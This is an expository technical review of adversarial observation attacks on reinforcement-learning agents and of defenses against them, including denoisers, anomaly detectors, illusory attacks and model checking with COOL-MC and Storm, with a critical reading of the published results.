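A denoising autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal observations, in the hope that it will turn an attacked observation back into a normal one. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, trained one on 5,000 observations from a simulated car driving without attacks. They compared it with a filter that adds random noise, as some certificates also do, and one that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the main patterns of variation in normal data. Their ensemble averages the outputs of all three. They tested each defense over 100 episodes on a highway and 100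 in a merging task.

| Defense | Highway reward | Highway collision rate | Merging reward | Merging collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defense | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, no defense | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, random noise | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, autoencoder | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, PCA | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, ensemble | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

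The autoencoder did little to improve the reward on the highway, and its design may be part of the reason. An autoencoder's middle layer is usually too narrow to carry all the information in the input, but this one has 64 units for an input of 25 numbers. It can therefore score well in training by copying its input, and if it does, it would copy the attack too.

The ensemble did much better, but the attacker didn't know about it. The experiment calculated the FGSM perturbation from the undefended policy and applied the filters afterwards. An adaptive attacker could calculate the gradient through the whole system, since the autoencoder is a neural network, PCA and averaging are linear operations, and the effect of the noise can be estimated by sampling. The collision rate of 0.09 doesn't measure how well the ensemble would do against that attacker.

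More recent denoisers use diffusion models, which learn to recover data from noise in many small steps. Two of them, DMBP and DP-DQN, also use the last few observations to work out what the current one should be. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested DP-DQN on the Atari game Freeway, where an undefended agent scores 34.1 without an attack. DP-DQN scored 29.0 against both PGD and PA-AD attacks with ε = 15/255 per pixel.

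Sun and colleagues think the denoisers do well because these attacks add noise to an image but rarely change its meaning, so a pedestrian on a crosswalk is still visible. Their own attack, SHIFT, uses another diffusion model, trained on normal play, to generate a plausible next frame. It steers the generation toward images that lead the victim to choose an action of low value in the true situation. One version, SHIFT-O, starts from the true history and might remove the pedestrian. The other, SHIFT-I, continues from the false frames the victim has already seen and might show the car already past the crosswalk.

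Against DP-DQN, SHIFT-O reduced the Freeway score to 21.8 and SHIFT-I reduced it to 10.6. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and the undefended agent normally scores 21. Under SHIFT-I, the agent with DP-DQN scored −21. The share of actions an attack changed was a poor measure of its harm. Rotating the Freeway image by one degree changed 27% of the victim's actions but left its score at 27.2, while SHIFT-O changed 23% and lowered the score more.

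These results show that DP-DQN's original bound excluded attacks a real attacker might use. They don't show that DP-DQN fails within that bound, because SHIFT doesn't keep each pixel within ε of its true value. SHIFT also steers its frames toward low error on a detector, an autoencoder trained to recognize normal images. The resulting error is about 1.0, compared with 4.4 for PGD at ε = 15/255. Sun and colleagues present the low error as evidence of realism, but they measure it with the same autoencoder that SHIFT optimizes against, so it is better evidence that an attacker can get low error on this kind of detector by optimizing against it.

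### Defenses that do more damage than the attack

A reactive defense alters observations whether or not anyone is attacking. *RoAd-RL* measures the resulting loss over 192 combinations of agent, attack and defense, with 600 episodes for each. The scores below compare the return, averaged over the values of ε, with the same agent's return without an attack or defense. A score of 1 means no loss. DQN and SAC are the algorithms that trained the agents.

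| Agent and attack | No defense | Moving average | Feature squeezing | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| Spacecraft, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC, FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.987 | 0.153 |

The moving average replaces each observation with the mean of the last three, and feature squeezing rounds the numbers coarsely. The detector replaces a suspicious observation with the last one it considered clean. For the spacecraft trained with DQN, the detector's score was about −2.02 under all three attacks in the benchmark, so the detector itself probably caused the poor result. The agent may have been trying to land using out-of-date readings.

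The benchmark's abstract describes the moving average as consistently strong. It helped the spacecraft, but it nearly halved the return of the SAC highway agent, which the attacks had not harmed. One of the highway agents scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every defense. This could mean that its policy is perfectly robust, or that it hardly uses its observations.

These tests are not adaptive either, because *RoAd-RL*'s software gives the attack access to the observation and the policy but not the defense. An attacker who knew about the moving average could push the reading in the same direction for three steps, and the average would then contain the full perturbation. The score of 0.752 is therefore an optimistic estimate of the spacecraft's performance against an attacker who knows the defense.

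### Messages between cooperating agents

Agents on a team often send each other messages, and one corrupted member can mislead the others. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, trained a malicious team member to send messages that lower the team's reward while otherwise behaving normally. Their defense filters messages with a detector that picks out those likely to be malicious and a reconstructor that tries to restore what the sender would normally have sent.

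The researchers trained the filter against a fixed attacker, using labels that showed which messages were malicious and copies of the originals to restore. The defense therefore relies on later attacks resembling the one used in training. It worked well against that attacker. In two versions of a game in which predators hunt prey together, the attack cut the team's return by 40% and 33%, and the filter recovered nearly all of the loss. In a simple traffic task, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and rose to 96.4% with the filter. Replacing either part of the defense with random choices left the team doing poorly, so both parts were necessary.

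Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it, a step most tests of reactive defenses leave out. The team's return in the two predator games fell again, by about 30% and 20%. The attacker had no access to the filter's internal parameters, so keeping them secret would not have prevented the drop.

As a remedy, they trained filters and attackers in turn and kept a growing collection of both. The resulting mixture of filters raised the expected return by 2% to 11% over a single filter in the predator games and in two battles in the video game StarCraft II. These gains are modest, and the expected return against the collected attackers doesn't measure worst-case performance. A white-box attacker like the one Standen and colleagues used would be a harder test.

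Other defenses monitor team members' actions instead of their messages. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) trains a network to predict the actions of normal robots, and labels a robot anomalous if its actions are, on average, too improbable. In one example, the method correctly flags a hostile robot at the start of a task, then clears it after it has acted normally for a while. A robot trained to avoid detection could learn to get cleared this way.

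*BARD-MARL* (2026) looks for corrupted agents among those that control traffic lights. It gives each agent a suspicion score after a run ends, which may help an operator remove a corrupted agent later but can't prevent harm during that run. Its tests use four attacks: forcing a fixed action, flipping observations, adding random noise, and coordinating the phases of several lights. None of these attackers learns to lower its suspicion score.

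### Attacks that match the victim's expectations

A single agent can also use prediction to check its own observations. In 2017, Lin and colleagues proposed a detector based on visual foresight. A separate network predicts the current image from earlier images and actions, and the agent compares the actions it would choose for the predicted and received images. A large difference suggests an attack. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues cite detection rates of up to 100% for this approach on some benchmarks. The method assumes that the attacker's images will conflict with what the agent has already seen and done.

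*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) looks instead for unusual sequences of actions. On Freeway, its detector made no mistakes in 12 of 15 combinations of attack and agent. But according to the paper, an attacker who knows about the detector could evade it by attacking less often, or by using a few perturbations to lure the victim into a chosen state.

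Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, asked how much harm an attacker can do while remaining hard to detect by any method. Their attacker minimizes the victim's return subject to a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the distribution of the victim's observations and actions under attack differs from the distribution without the attack. If the divergence is zero, the attack is called a perfect illusory attack, and no test based on those observations and actions can detect it better than guessing.

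Their smallest example has two starting states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and the victim must choose the right action for its state. An attacker that always reports the wrong state reduces the expected return from 1 to 0, but the victim then sees A two-thirds of the time, and after enough runs it can tell that something is wrong. A perfect illusory attack always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half of the time when the state is B. The victim then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. Its expected return is 1/6 (the two states carry different rewards), so this attack does slightly less harm but is undetectable.

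In longer tasks, the researchers replaced the first observation with its mirror image, then generated each later observation by simulating the effect of the victim's actual action on the previous false observation. The victim therefore sees a system that responds normally to its actions, while the real system is in a different state. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train illusory attackers limited to ε = 0.2, where ε bounds the overall size of the change rather than the change in each number. The detector had learned the normal dynamics, and the researchers set it to raise a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes. Each cell gives the victim's return, followed by the share of episodes in which the detector reported an attack.

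| Task | No attack | Ordinary learned attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189.4 (3.2%) | −1387.0 (100%) | −980.0 (3.6%) | −1204.8 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2594.6 (3.1%) | −1643.8 (100%) | −240.6 (0%) | 5.9 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958.1 (2.8%) | −761.5 (95.6%) | −260.9 (1.6%) | 679.2 (3.1%) |

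The detector identifies ordinary attacks almost perfectly but is useless against illusory ones. Ten volunteers who watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum also had trouble spotting illusory attacks. They marked as suspicious 34% of normal videos, 32% of videos with a learned illusory attack, and over 80% of videos with ordinary attacks.

An attacker does less damage when it has to stay hidden. The HalfCheetah agent's return was −241 when the attacker stayed hidden and −1644 when it did not, and the perfect attack reduced the Hopper agent's return by only 29%. A detector can therefore reduce the harm even from an attacker it never catches.

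For the learned illusory attacks, Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced the divergence with a rough estimate, based on how far each observation was from the one the victim would expect next. The low detection rates show only that one detector rarely caught these attacks, and a better one might catch them. The perfect attack is undetectable by definition, but the attacker has to control every observation from the first step, change it by as much as necessary, and know the dynamics well enough to simulate them. A tight ε may rule out the perfect attack.

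Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software alone may not be enough and suggest protecting the observation channel. An independent sensor could help, because an attack that matches the victim's expectations usually has to depart from the true state. Sun and colleagues point out that a single true observation would expose SHIFT-I if it arrived before the harm was done. SHIFT-O stays closer to the true state, but objects that suddenly vanish can reveal it. Sun and colleagues consider it an open problem to find an attack that changes what an image means, fits the victim's history, and stays close to the true state.

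## Model checking a defended agent against one fixed attack

The tests of reactive defenses described so far averaged a defended agent's results over a sample of episodes. Model checking instead calculates over every possible run. Gross and colleagues did this in 2023 for teams of cooperating agents. They attacked each agent's observations, gave each agent a denoiser, and computed the probability of failure with and without each. The probabilities are exact, but they cover only one attack, the same one used to train the denoisers.

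### Building only the states a team can reach

A Markov chain needs one rule for what happens in each state, so Gross and colleagues combine the team's policies into a joint policy. In each state, their software computes each agent's observation, runs that agent's network on it to get an action, and combines the actions into one joint action. No agent has to observe everything, but the observations together must contain enough information to determine what can happen next.

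COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm, then builds the induced Markov chain one state at a time. It begins with the starting state, gets the joint action, and looks up in the MDP which states that action can lead to and with what probabilities. It adds those states, does the same for each of them, and stops when no new states appear, so it never builds states that the team cannot reach. Storm then computes the probability of the chosen property on the finished chain.

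The attack and the denoiser enter between the observation and the action. If agent *i* would normally observe *oᵢ*, its action is

*aᵢ* = πᵢ(*Dᵢ*(δᵢ(*oᵢ*))),

where δᵢ is the attack, *Dᵢ* the denoiser and πᵢ the policy. Leaving out the attack, the denoiser, both or neither gives four versions of the team, each with its own chain.

For example, suppose the single-track train has a denoiser that rounds every reading to the nearest whole number. An attack that lowers readings by 0.6 turns the 1 for an occupied track into 0.4. The denoiser rounds this to 0, and the train goes. COOL-MC then builds only the states "occupied" and "collided", not "clear" or "arrived". If the attack lowers readings by 0.4 instead, the denoiser rounds 0.6 back to 1, the train waits, and COOL-MC builds the original four-state chain.

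The method works because the attack, the denoiser and the policy are all fixed functions of the current observation. A defense with memory, such as the moving average or the diffusion denoisers, would need a larger model whose states also record past observations. If a policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, the 2023 method always uses the most probable action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) verifies such policies directly.

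### Three benchmarks

The largest benchmark is a small factory, or job shop, with two jobs and four machines. A separate agent controls each machine. Operations use energy, whose price changes during the day. 10% of operations are delayed. A run fails if two machines work on the same job at once, a machine starts an operation too early, or the money runs out.

The three trains described earlier are another benchmark. The last is the dining philosophers, a textbook puzzle in which agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors. An agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. The run ends if two agents reach for the same fork or if one starves, so a good team keeps the run going forever.

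The chains in the table describe the teams without an attack or denoiser. They are used to compute the probabilities that the factory finishes all its jobs, that all the trains arrive, and that the philosophers' run ends.

| Benchmark | States in full model | Transitions in full model | States in chain | Transitions in chain | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop | 10,331,493 | 2,037,223,057 | 11,629 | 27,157 | 8,440 |
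| Trains | 217 | 31,372 | 11 | 16 | 7 |
| Three philosophers | 190 | 855 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Gross and colleagues also tried to compute the highest probability with which any policy could finish all the jobs, but Storm ran out of memory after 22 minutes on a computer with 16 GB. The trained team's chain has almost 900 times fewer states, and Storm calculated that the team finishes its jobs with probability 0.58.

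That calculation doesn't show how good 0.58 is, because finding the best possible probability requires the full model. For the trains, Storm could check the full model, and the trained team matched the best possible probability of 0.99. The memory limit on the job shop depends on the computer. Two billion transitions at 16 bytes each take up about 33 GB, so a larger machine might be able to check the whole model.

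The saving can be much smaller in other environments. In *COOL-MC*, the paper that introduced the tool, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) tested an agent that has to avoid two obstacles on a 10×10 grid. The full model had 1,077,628 states and the chain had 1,000,000, which is 100³, the number of ways to place an agent and two obstacles on 100 squares. The policy apparently ruled out none of these arrangements. It did reduce the transitions from 119 million to 29 million, enough for Storm to finish on a laptop, but a 12×12 grid was too large. The number of reachable states depends on everything that moves in the environment, including things the agent doesn't control, so an unpredictable opponent could make the chain much larger.

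The number of agents also limits the method. Gross and colleagues tested this by adding philosophers to the table. Storm ran out of memory on the full model with 11 agents. The joint-policy method reached 18, but at 19 the model was too large for the software to parse. Although the team takes only one joint action in each state, the software makes a separate call for every possible joint action. With two actions per agent, 18 agents require 2¹⁸ = 262,144 calls per state, and each further agent doubles the number.

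### Results with and without the attack and the denoiser

The attack was FGSM with ε = 0.1, applied to every agent in every state. To train the denoisers, Gross and colleagues collected states while the agents were learning: 1,000 for the job shop, 11 for the trains and 7 for the philosophers. They attacked each state with FGSM and trained a network to return the original from either the clean or the attacked version. They added thousands of artificial examples by shuffling the numbers in the attacked versions.

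| Property | Neither | Attack only | Denoiser only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop: jobs not finished | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Job shop: two machines on one job | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Job shop: wrong order | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Job shop: bankruptcy | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Trains: not all arrive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Trains: delay | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
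| Trains: train 2 arrives before train 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Philosophers: run ends in failure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two more properties, running out of time in the job shop and a train crash, had probability 0 in all four versions.

The attack made bankruptcy 25 times as likely, and the denoiser removed the whole increase. Model checking is useful for an event this rare because simulated counts vary: 1,000 runs of the defended team would average four bankruptcies, but one or eight would not be surprising. The choice of property to check also matters. In the table, the attack raised the probability of bankruptcy by almost 0.1 but the probability of not finishing the jobs by only 0.02, so a test that only counted finished jobs would have missed most of the change.

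For the trains, the attack raised the probability of a failed run from 0.01 to 0.1. That is close to the probability of a delay, 0.0975, so the attack may have made the agents mishandle delays from which they normally recover. The attack didn't affect the order of arrival, which was the example Gross and colleagues used to argue that rewards are not sufficient. They don't report the teams' returns under attack, so the experiment doesn't show that an attack can cause harm without a noticeable drop in return.

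The dining philosophers are the exception to the good results. The team never fails without an attack or a denoiser, but with the denoiser it always fails, even when there is no attack. The defense does as much damage here as the attack. Gross and colleagues write that the denoisers do not reduce performance in most cases, which is true of nine of the ten properties.

The small size of the philosophers' chain helps explain such an extreme result. It has seven states and seven transitions, so each state has exactly one successor and the probability of failure can only be 0 or 1. Changing a single action can switch it from one to the other. The denoisers may also have learned badly, though probably not for lack of data, since they trained on seven collected states, as many as the chain contains. The paper reports training losses between 0.0005 and 0.2 · 10⁷. The second number could be a misprint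 for 0.2 · 10⁻⁷, but if it is correct, at least one denoiser had learned almost nothing.

Simulation would also have revealed this problem, since every run fails, but only if a developer ran the defended team without an attack. A developer who tested the team only under attack might have blamed the attacker.

### What the exact probabilities cover

Gross (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that Storm's results are exact only up to a small numerical error. That error is unimportant here, but each result applies to only one policy, one denoiser and one rule for altering observations, which is a more serious limit.

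Gross and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the policies' weights and the environment model, and a defender who knows the policies, the environment and the attack method. FGSM computes its perturbation from the policy's gradient alone and does not account for the denoiser, but the denoiser was trained on FGSM examples with the same ε. The experiment does not include an adaptive attack, such as the one Xue and colleagues trained against their frozen message filter.

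The attack is also poorly matched to the attacker's stated goal. In Gross and colleagues' example, the adversary wants production costs to exceed a threshold. But FGSM does not account for costs or later steps, and it attacks each agent separately, so it cannot coordinate changes across the team.

The bankruptcy result therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case probability, *p\** ≥ 0.004. The defended team goes bankrupt just as often without the attack, so the attack does not raise this bound. For the philosophers, the probability of failure under attack is 1, the maximum, so *p\** = 1 both with and without the denoiser. This is the only nonzero worst-case probability that the experiment establishes exactly, and it means the defense fails completely.

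According to the paper's introduction, the method "guarantees that CMARL agents still comply with given safety requirements" (CMARL is cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning). For a team under attack, this is true only if the real attacker uses exactly the attack in the model. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool for testing policies, lists the 2023 study among works that "formally verify adversarial attacks". That description is better because the method computes the effect of one attack.

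Gross and colleagues point out that any other attack could replace FGSM, but covering every attack at once requires a model that leaves the attacker's choice open. Leaving it open can change the result considerably, as it does for the taxi agent, which FGSM failed to harm.

In these benchmarks, however, rounding each observed number to the nearest whole number would have been a much simpler and provably effective defense. The paper defines every feature of a state as a whole number, and observations consist of these features. If the attacker can change each number by at most 0.1, rounding always restores the original observation, even against adaptive attacks. Every probability in the table's "Neither" column would then also hold under any allowed attack, and the philosophers would never fail.

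Rounding works only because the true values are far apart compared with ε. It would not help with camera images or other measurements that can take almost any value. The benchmarks were therefore an easy test for a denoiser, and one of the neural denoisers still failed it.

Gross and colleagues showed that the calculation is possible on small models of job scheduling, transportation and resource allocation problems, but they did not test a factory, railway or other system in use. The paper's conclusion claims more than this, describing the method as "successfully applied to real-life applications such as job scheduling, transportation, and resource allocation". The modeled factory has two jobs, and a broken machine works again one time step later. The train network has 217 states, few enough to check in full. The third benchmark is a textbook puzzle. Gross and colleagues adapted the first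 two from research competitions, and they say they were not trying to train the best possible agents.

### An earlier study with a moving adversary

Two years earlier, *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) used model checking on defenses against a moving adversary. The agent crosses a 6×6 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. It gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for a collision, and loses 1 for any other step. Episodes last at most 100 steps.

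Some adversaries patrolled a few squares near the goal, and another learned by trial and error to collide with the agent. The learning adversary was the most harmful, causing a collision in 86% of episodes when the agent could not see the neighboring squares and in about 40% when it could.

The researchers tried three defenses against the learning adversary. Two used reward shaping, which adds an extra term to the reward during training. This term depended on the distance to the goal in one defense and on how often the agent had avoided collisions at its current location in the other. The third defense made the agent take its second choice whenever its preferred move would lead into the adversary. After training, the researchers built a Markov chain of the agent's movements and used PRISM to compute the probability that the agent would reach the goal.

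| Defense | Collision rate | Reaches goal within 100 steps | Ever reaches goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward shaping, distance | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Reward shaping, collisions | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-choice rule | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The second-choice rule prevents all collisions, but the agent never reaches the goal, much like the single-track train that waits forever. A developer who checked only for collisions would have picked this defense. However, the drop in the agent's reward had already revealed the problem, so the model checker was not needed to find it.

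The probability of 1 for the distance-based defense looks better than it is. Episodes end after 100 steps, so the relevant number is 0.1.

Even that number is doubtful, because the chain records only the agent's own location, while the agent's next action depends on where the adversary is. At best, the chain averages over the situations that occurred in the 100 episodes the researchers used to build it. Gross and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a complete model of the environment.

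The published rewards suggest that the simplification matters. With the distance-based defense, the agent collected an average total of 45,240 points over 2,000 training episodes, or about 23 per episode. A successful episode earns at most 91 points and a failed one loses about 100. Unless the totals include large bonuses from reward shaping, the agent must have reached the goal in at least about 64% of episodes, compared with the 10% given by the chain.

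Nouwou Mindom and colleagues describe their results as lower and upper bounds on the agent's safety, but the calculations cover only one trained adversary, so they don't bound what other adversaries could do. None of the three properties they checked involves collisions. Overall, they conclude that the agent was not safe in any of the four cases.

### Later work with COOL-MC

No later paper appears to repeat the four-way comparison with a different attack or with more robust denoisers. The companion study on the taxi had already used COOL-MC to examine attacks on single agents. Since then, most work with the tool has verified and explained policies that are not under attack.

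Some of this work extends model checking to more kinds of policies. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) adapted the method to agents that take turns. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) replaced the trained network with a language model. COOL-MC described each state in words and turned the model's reply into an action. This required fixed random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. The language models mostly did worse than agents trained by reinforcement learning.

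Other studies address more realistic problems. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records. The trained policy achieved the best possible probability of survival in the model, but its choices depended mostly on earlier doses and little on changes in the patient's condition. Gross suggests that it might fail on patients unlike those in the data. The probability of survival alone would not have revealed this. Two other *COOL-MC* papers (both 2026) apply the tool to managing blood platelet stocks and maintaining bridges.

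Gross's study of weight-space programming contains a close parallel to the philosophers' denoiser. Language models wrote the weights of small policy networks directly, without training. In one run, the language model edited the network to agree more often with a list of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network no longer met its safety requirement. After Gross gave the language model the model checker's result, it repaired the network in one round. A denoiser can likewise restore most observations correctly and still ruin the few decisions that safety depends on, so a low average error does not show that a defense is harmless.

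Size is still a problem for teams of agents. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) note in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so even testing takes a lot of computation. They use testing instead of model checking, and reduce the number of test runs by starting from states where the agents disagree about how well the team will do. Their method looks for failures of cooperation that occur without an attacker.

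Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, list multi-agent systems among the field's open challenges. They add that opponents that choose their own strategy make verification harder still, because it must account for the worst the opponent could do.

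## Model checking against every attack within a bound

A model checker can turn an attacked victim into a Markov chain only if the attack follows a fixed rule, as FGSM does. In their 2022 study of the taxi agent, Gross and colleagues covered every attack within a bound by leaving the attacker's choice open. This produces an MDP in which the attacker chooses the actions, and the model checker finds the most harmful ones.

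### Leaving the attacker's choice open

The software begins with the starting state. It lists every observation the attacker could show the victim there, runs the victim's network on each one, and collects the resulting actions. It then looks up where those actions can lead, adds the new states to the model, and does the same for each of them. If π is the victim's policy and *B*(*s*) is the set of observations the attacker can produce in state *s*, the collected actions are

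Ω(*s*) = {π(*o′*) : *o′* in *B*(*s*)}.

In the single-track example with ε = 0.4, no allowed reading changes what the train does. Each set contains one action, so the model is still the original Markov chain, and the probability of collision is 0.02 under every allowed attack. With ε = 0.6, both sets contain both actions, so the highest probability of collision is 1 and the lowest probability of arrival is 0. The model checker finds both results without anyone having to propose an attack.

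The environment responds only to the victim's action, so perturbations that cause the same action have the same effect. The model therefore needs at most one branch per action in each state, although the software still has to run the network on every perturbation.

A model checker can use value iteration to find the highest probability of failure. It starts with an estimate of 1 for states where the victim has failed and 0 for all others. In each remaining state, it computes the average estimate over the next states for every available action and keeps the highest average. It repeats this until the estimates barely change. This can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, according to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), but it often outperforms general-purpose linear programming solvers on common benchmarks. The result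 also contains the attack, which is to show the victim, in each state, any observation that causes the most harmful action.

The main drawback is memory use, because the model has to include every state that any allowed attack can reach. In the job shop benchmark, Storm could handle the trained team's chain but not the full model. A model with open choices would be between the two in size, depending on how many actions the attacker can cause. In the sepsis study, Gross cites the lack of open choices as one reason checking a trained policy is so much more efficient.

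### How much change to tolerate

An attack may raise the probability of failure by an amount too small to matter, so the definition of robustness includes a tolerance, τ. Let *p* be the probability of failure without an attack and *p\** the highest probability that any allowed attack can cause. The victim is (ε, τ)-robust if

|*p\** − *p*| ≤ τ.

For a goal the victim is supposed to achieve, *p\** is instead the lowest probability of success an attack can cause. Gross and colleagues call the change in probability the attack's impact. Their definition lets the attacker change one chosen number in the observation, called a feature, by up to ε, so a victim can be robust to changes in one feature but not in another.

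With ε = 0.6, the single-track train has *p* = 0.02 and *p\** = 1 for collisions. The impact is 0.98, so the train is robust only if τ is at least 0.98.

The definition measures how much an attack changes the probability of failure, but not how high that probability was without the attack. A victim that already fails 90% of the time is robust against increases in failure for any τ of 0.1 or more. The dining philosophers whose denoiser made them fail every time, even without an attack, would count as perfectly robust, since no attack can make them fail more often. Anyone who uses this definition to judge a defense should therefore also report *p\**, or measure the change from the undefended victim's failure probability without an attack.

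### The strongest attack is the solution of an MDP

The idea of solving for the strongest attack on a fixed victim predates the taxi study. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) define a state-adversarial MDP, an ordinary MDP plus the set *B*(*s*) of false observations allowed in each state. A false observation doesn't change the true state, and the environment responds to the true state and the victim's action.

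For a fixed victim, they construct a second MDP, in which the attacker is the agent. Its actions are the observations it can show the victim. The probability of each next state comes from the victim's response to the false observation and the environment's response to the victim. The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and showing a forbidden observation carries such a large penalty that the best attacker never does it. The optimal policy of this MDP is the strongest attack. The victim's expected return under it satisfies

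*V*(*s*) = min over *o′* in *B*(*s*) of Σₐ π(*a* | *o′*) Σₛ′ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*V*(*s′*)],

where *R* is the reward and γ, which is below 1, is the discount factor. Starting from any estimate of *V* and repeatedly applying the right-hand side always leads to the same answer, because each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

The proof also shows that the strongest attack doesn't need randomness. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no memory and leave other attackers to future work. But in a finite MDP with discounted rewards, memory never helps an agent that can see the state, so an attacker with memory could not do more harm to a victim that reacts only to its current observation. Nor could memory help the attacker raise the probability that the victim ever fails. For failure within a time limit, the strongest attack may depend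 on how many steps are left, and a model checker handles this by working backward from the limit.

The equation also covers victims that choose their actions at random. Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.9 on one reading and 0.6 on another. The attacker can lower the probability of braking to 0.6, but no further. Treating "brake" and "don't brake" as actions the attacker can freely choose between would overstate the attacker's power, so it would give only an upper bound on the harm.

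An attacker that considers each step separately can miss the strongest attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), the paper that introduced PA-AD, proves this for an attacker that always pushes the victim toward the action that looks worst if the victim then continues as usual. Suppose the victim chooses between two routes. The first gives a reward of 4 without further interference and 3 with it, while the second gives 5 without interference and 0 with it. The short-sighted attacker pushes the victim onto the first route because 4 is less than 5, so the victim gets 3. The strongest attacker would reduce the reward to 0 by pushing the victim onto the second route and interfering again.

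The attack that lowers the return most may not be the most dangerous one. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) describes an attacker that raises the victim's reward. If unsafe behavior earns more reward, for example because a car is rewarded for driving faster, this attack can make the victim break its safety limits while its reward is higher than usual. Model checking avoids this problem because it defines the attacker's goal as causing the safety failure, not lowering the return.

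Finding a policy that does well under attack is much harder than finding the strongest attack on a given policy. Zhang and colleagues show this with a three-state, two-action example. Without an attack, the best policy earns 1 point per step, which adds up to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. If the attacker can make any state look like any other, it can make this policy choose wrongly every time, and the return falls to 0. A policy that chooses at random earns 50 with or without the attack. One that always takes the first action earns 100 from two of the starting states and 0 from the third. Under attack, no policy is best from all three states, whereas an ordinary finite MDP always has a policy that is best from every state.

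### Tested harm and worst-case harm

Gross and colleagues compared the exact worst case with FGSM applied to the whole observation and with their own targeted attack, which applies FGSM to a single feature. They chose the feature by using the model checker to compute how much attacking each one would change the probability of a particular failure. The table gives the impact of each attack and the worst case for the listed feature.

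| Failure | Feature | ε | FGSM, all features | Targeted attack | Worst case, one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel | 2 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Taxi's *y* coordinate | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi drives around forever with a passenger | "Done" flag | 1 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Taxi drives around forever without a passenger | "Done" flag | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
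| Agent hits an obstacle within 100 steps | Obstacle's *x* coordinate | 1 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Power grid has a blackout within 100 steps | Non-renewable energy | 1 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Stock trader goes bankrupt | Selling price | 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

Testing the stock trader with both attacks would have shown that they raised the probability of bankruptcy by at most 0.08, but changing the selling price by no more than 1 can raise it by 0.81.

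FGSM tries to change the victim's actions but does not aim for any particular failure. The taxi has to pick up a passenger before it can run out of fuel with one on board, and an attack that disrupts every decision may prevent the pickup. Gross and colleagues make a similar point about failures that require some correct decisions. FGSM's impact of 0.00 on this failure therefore doesn't mean the taxi was still working properly. The targeted attack disrupts less but still shifts the chosen feature by the full ε whenever the gradient is not zero. The strongest attack can use smaller changes and leave some observations unchanged.

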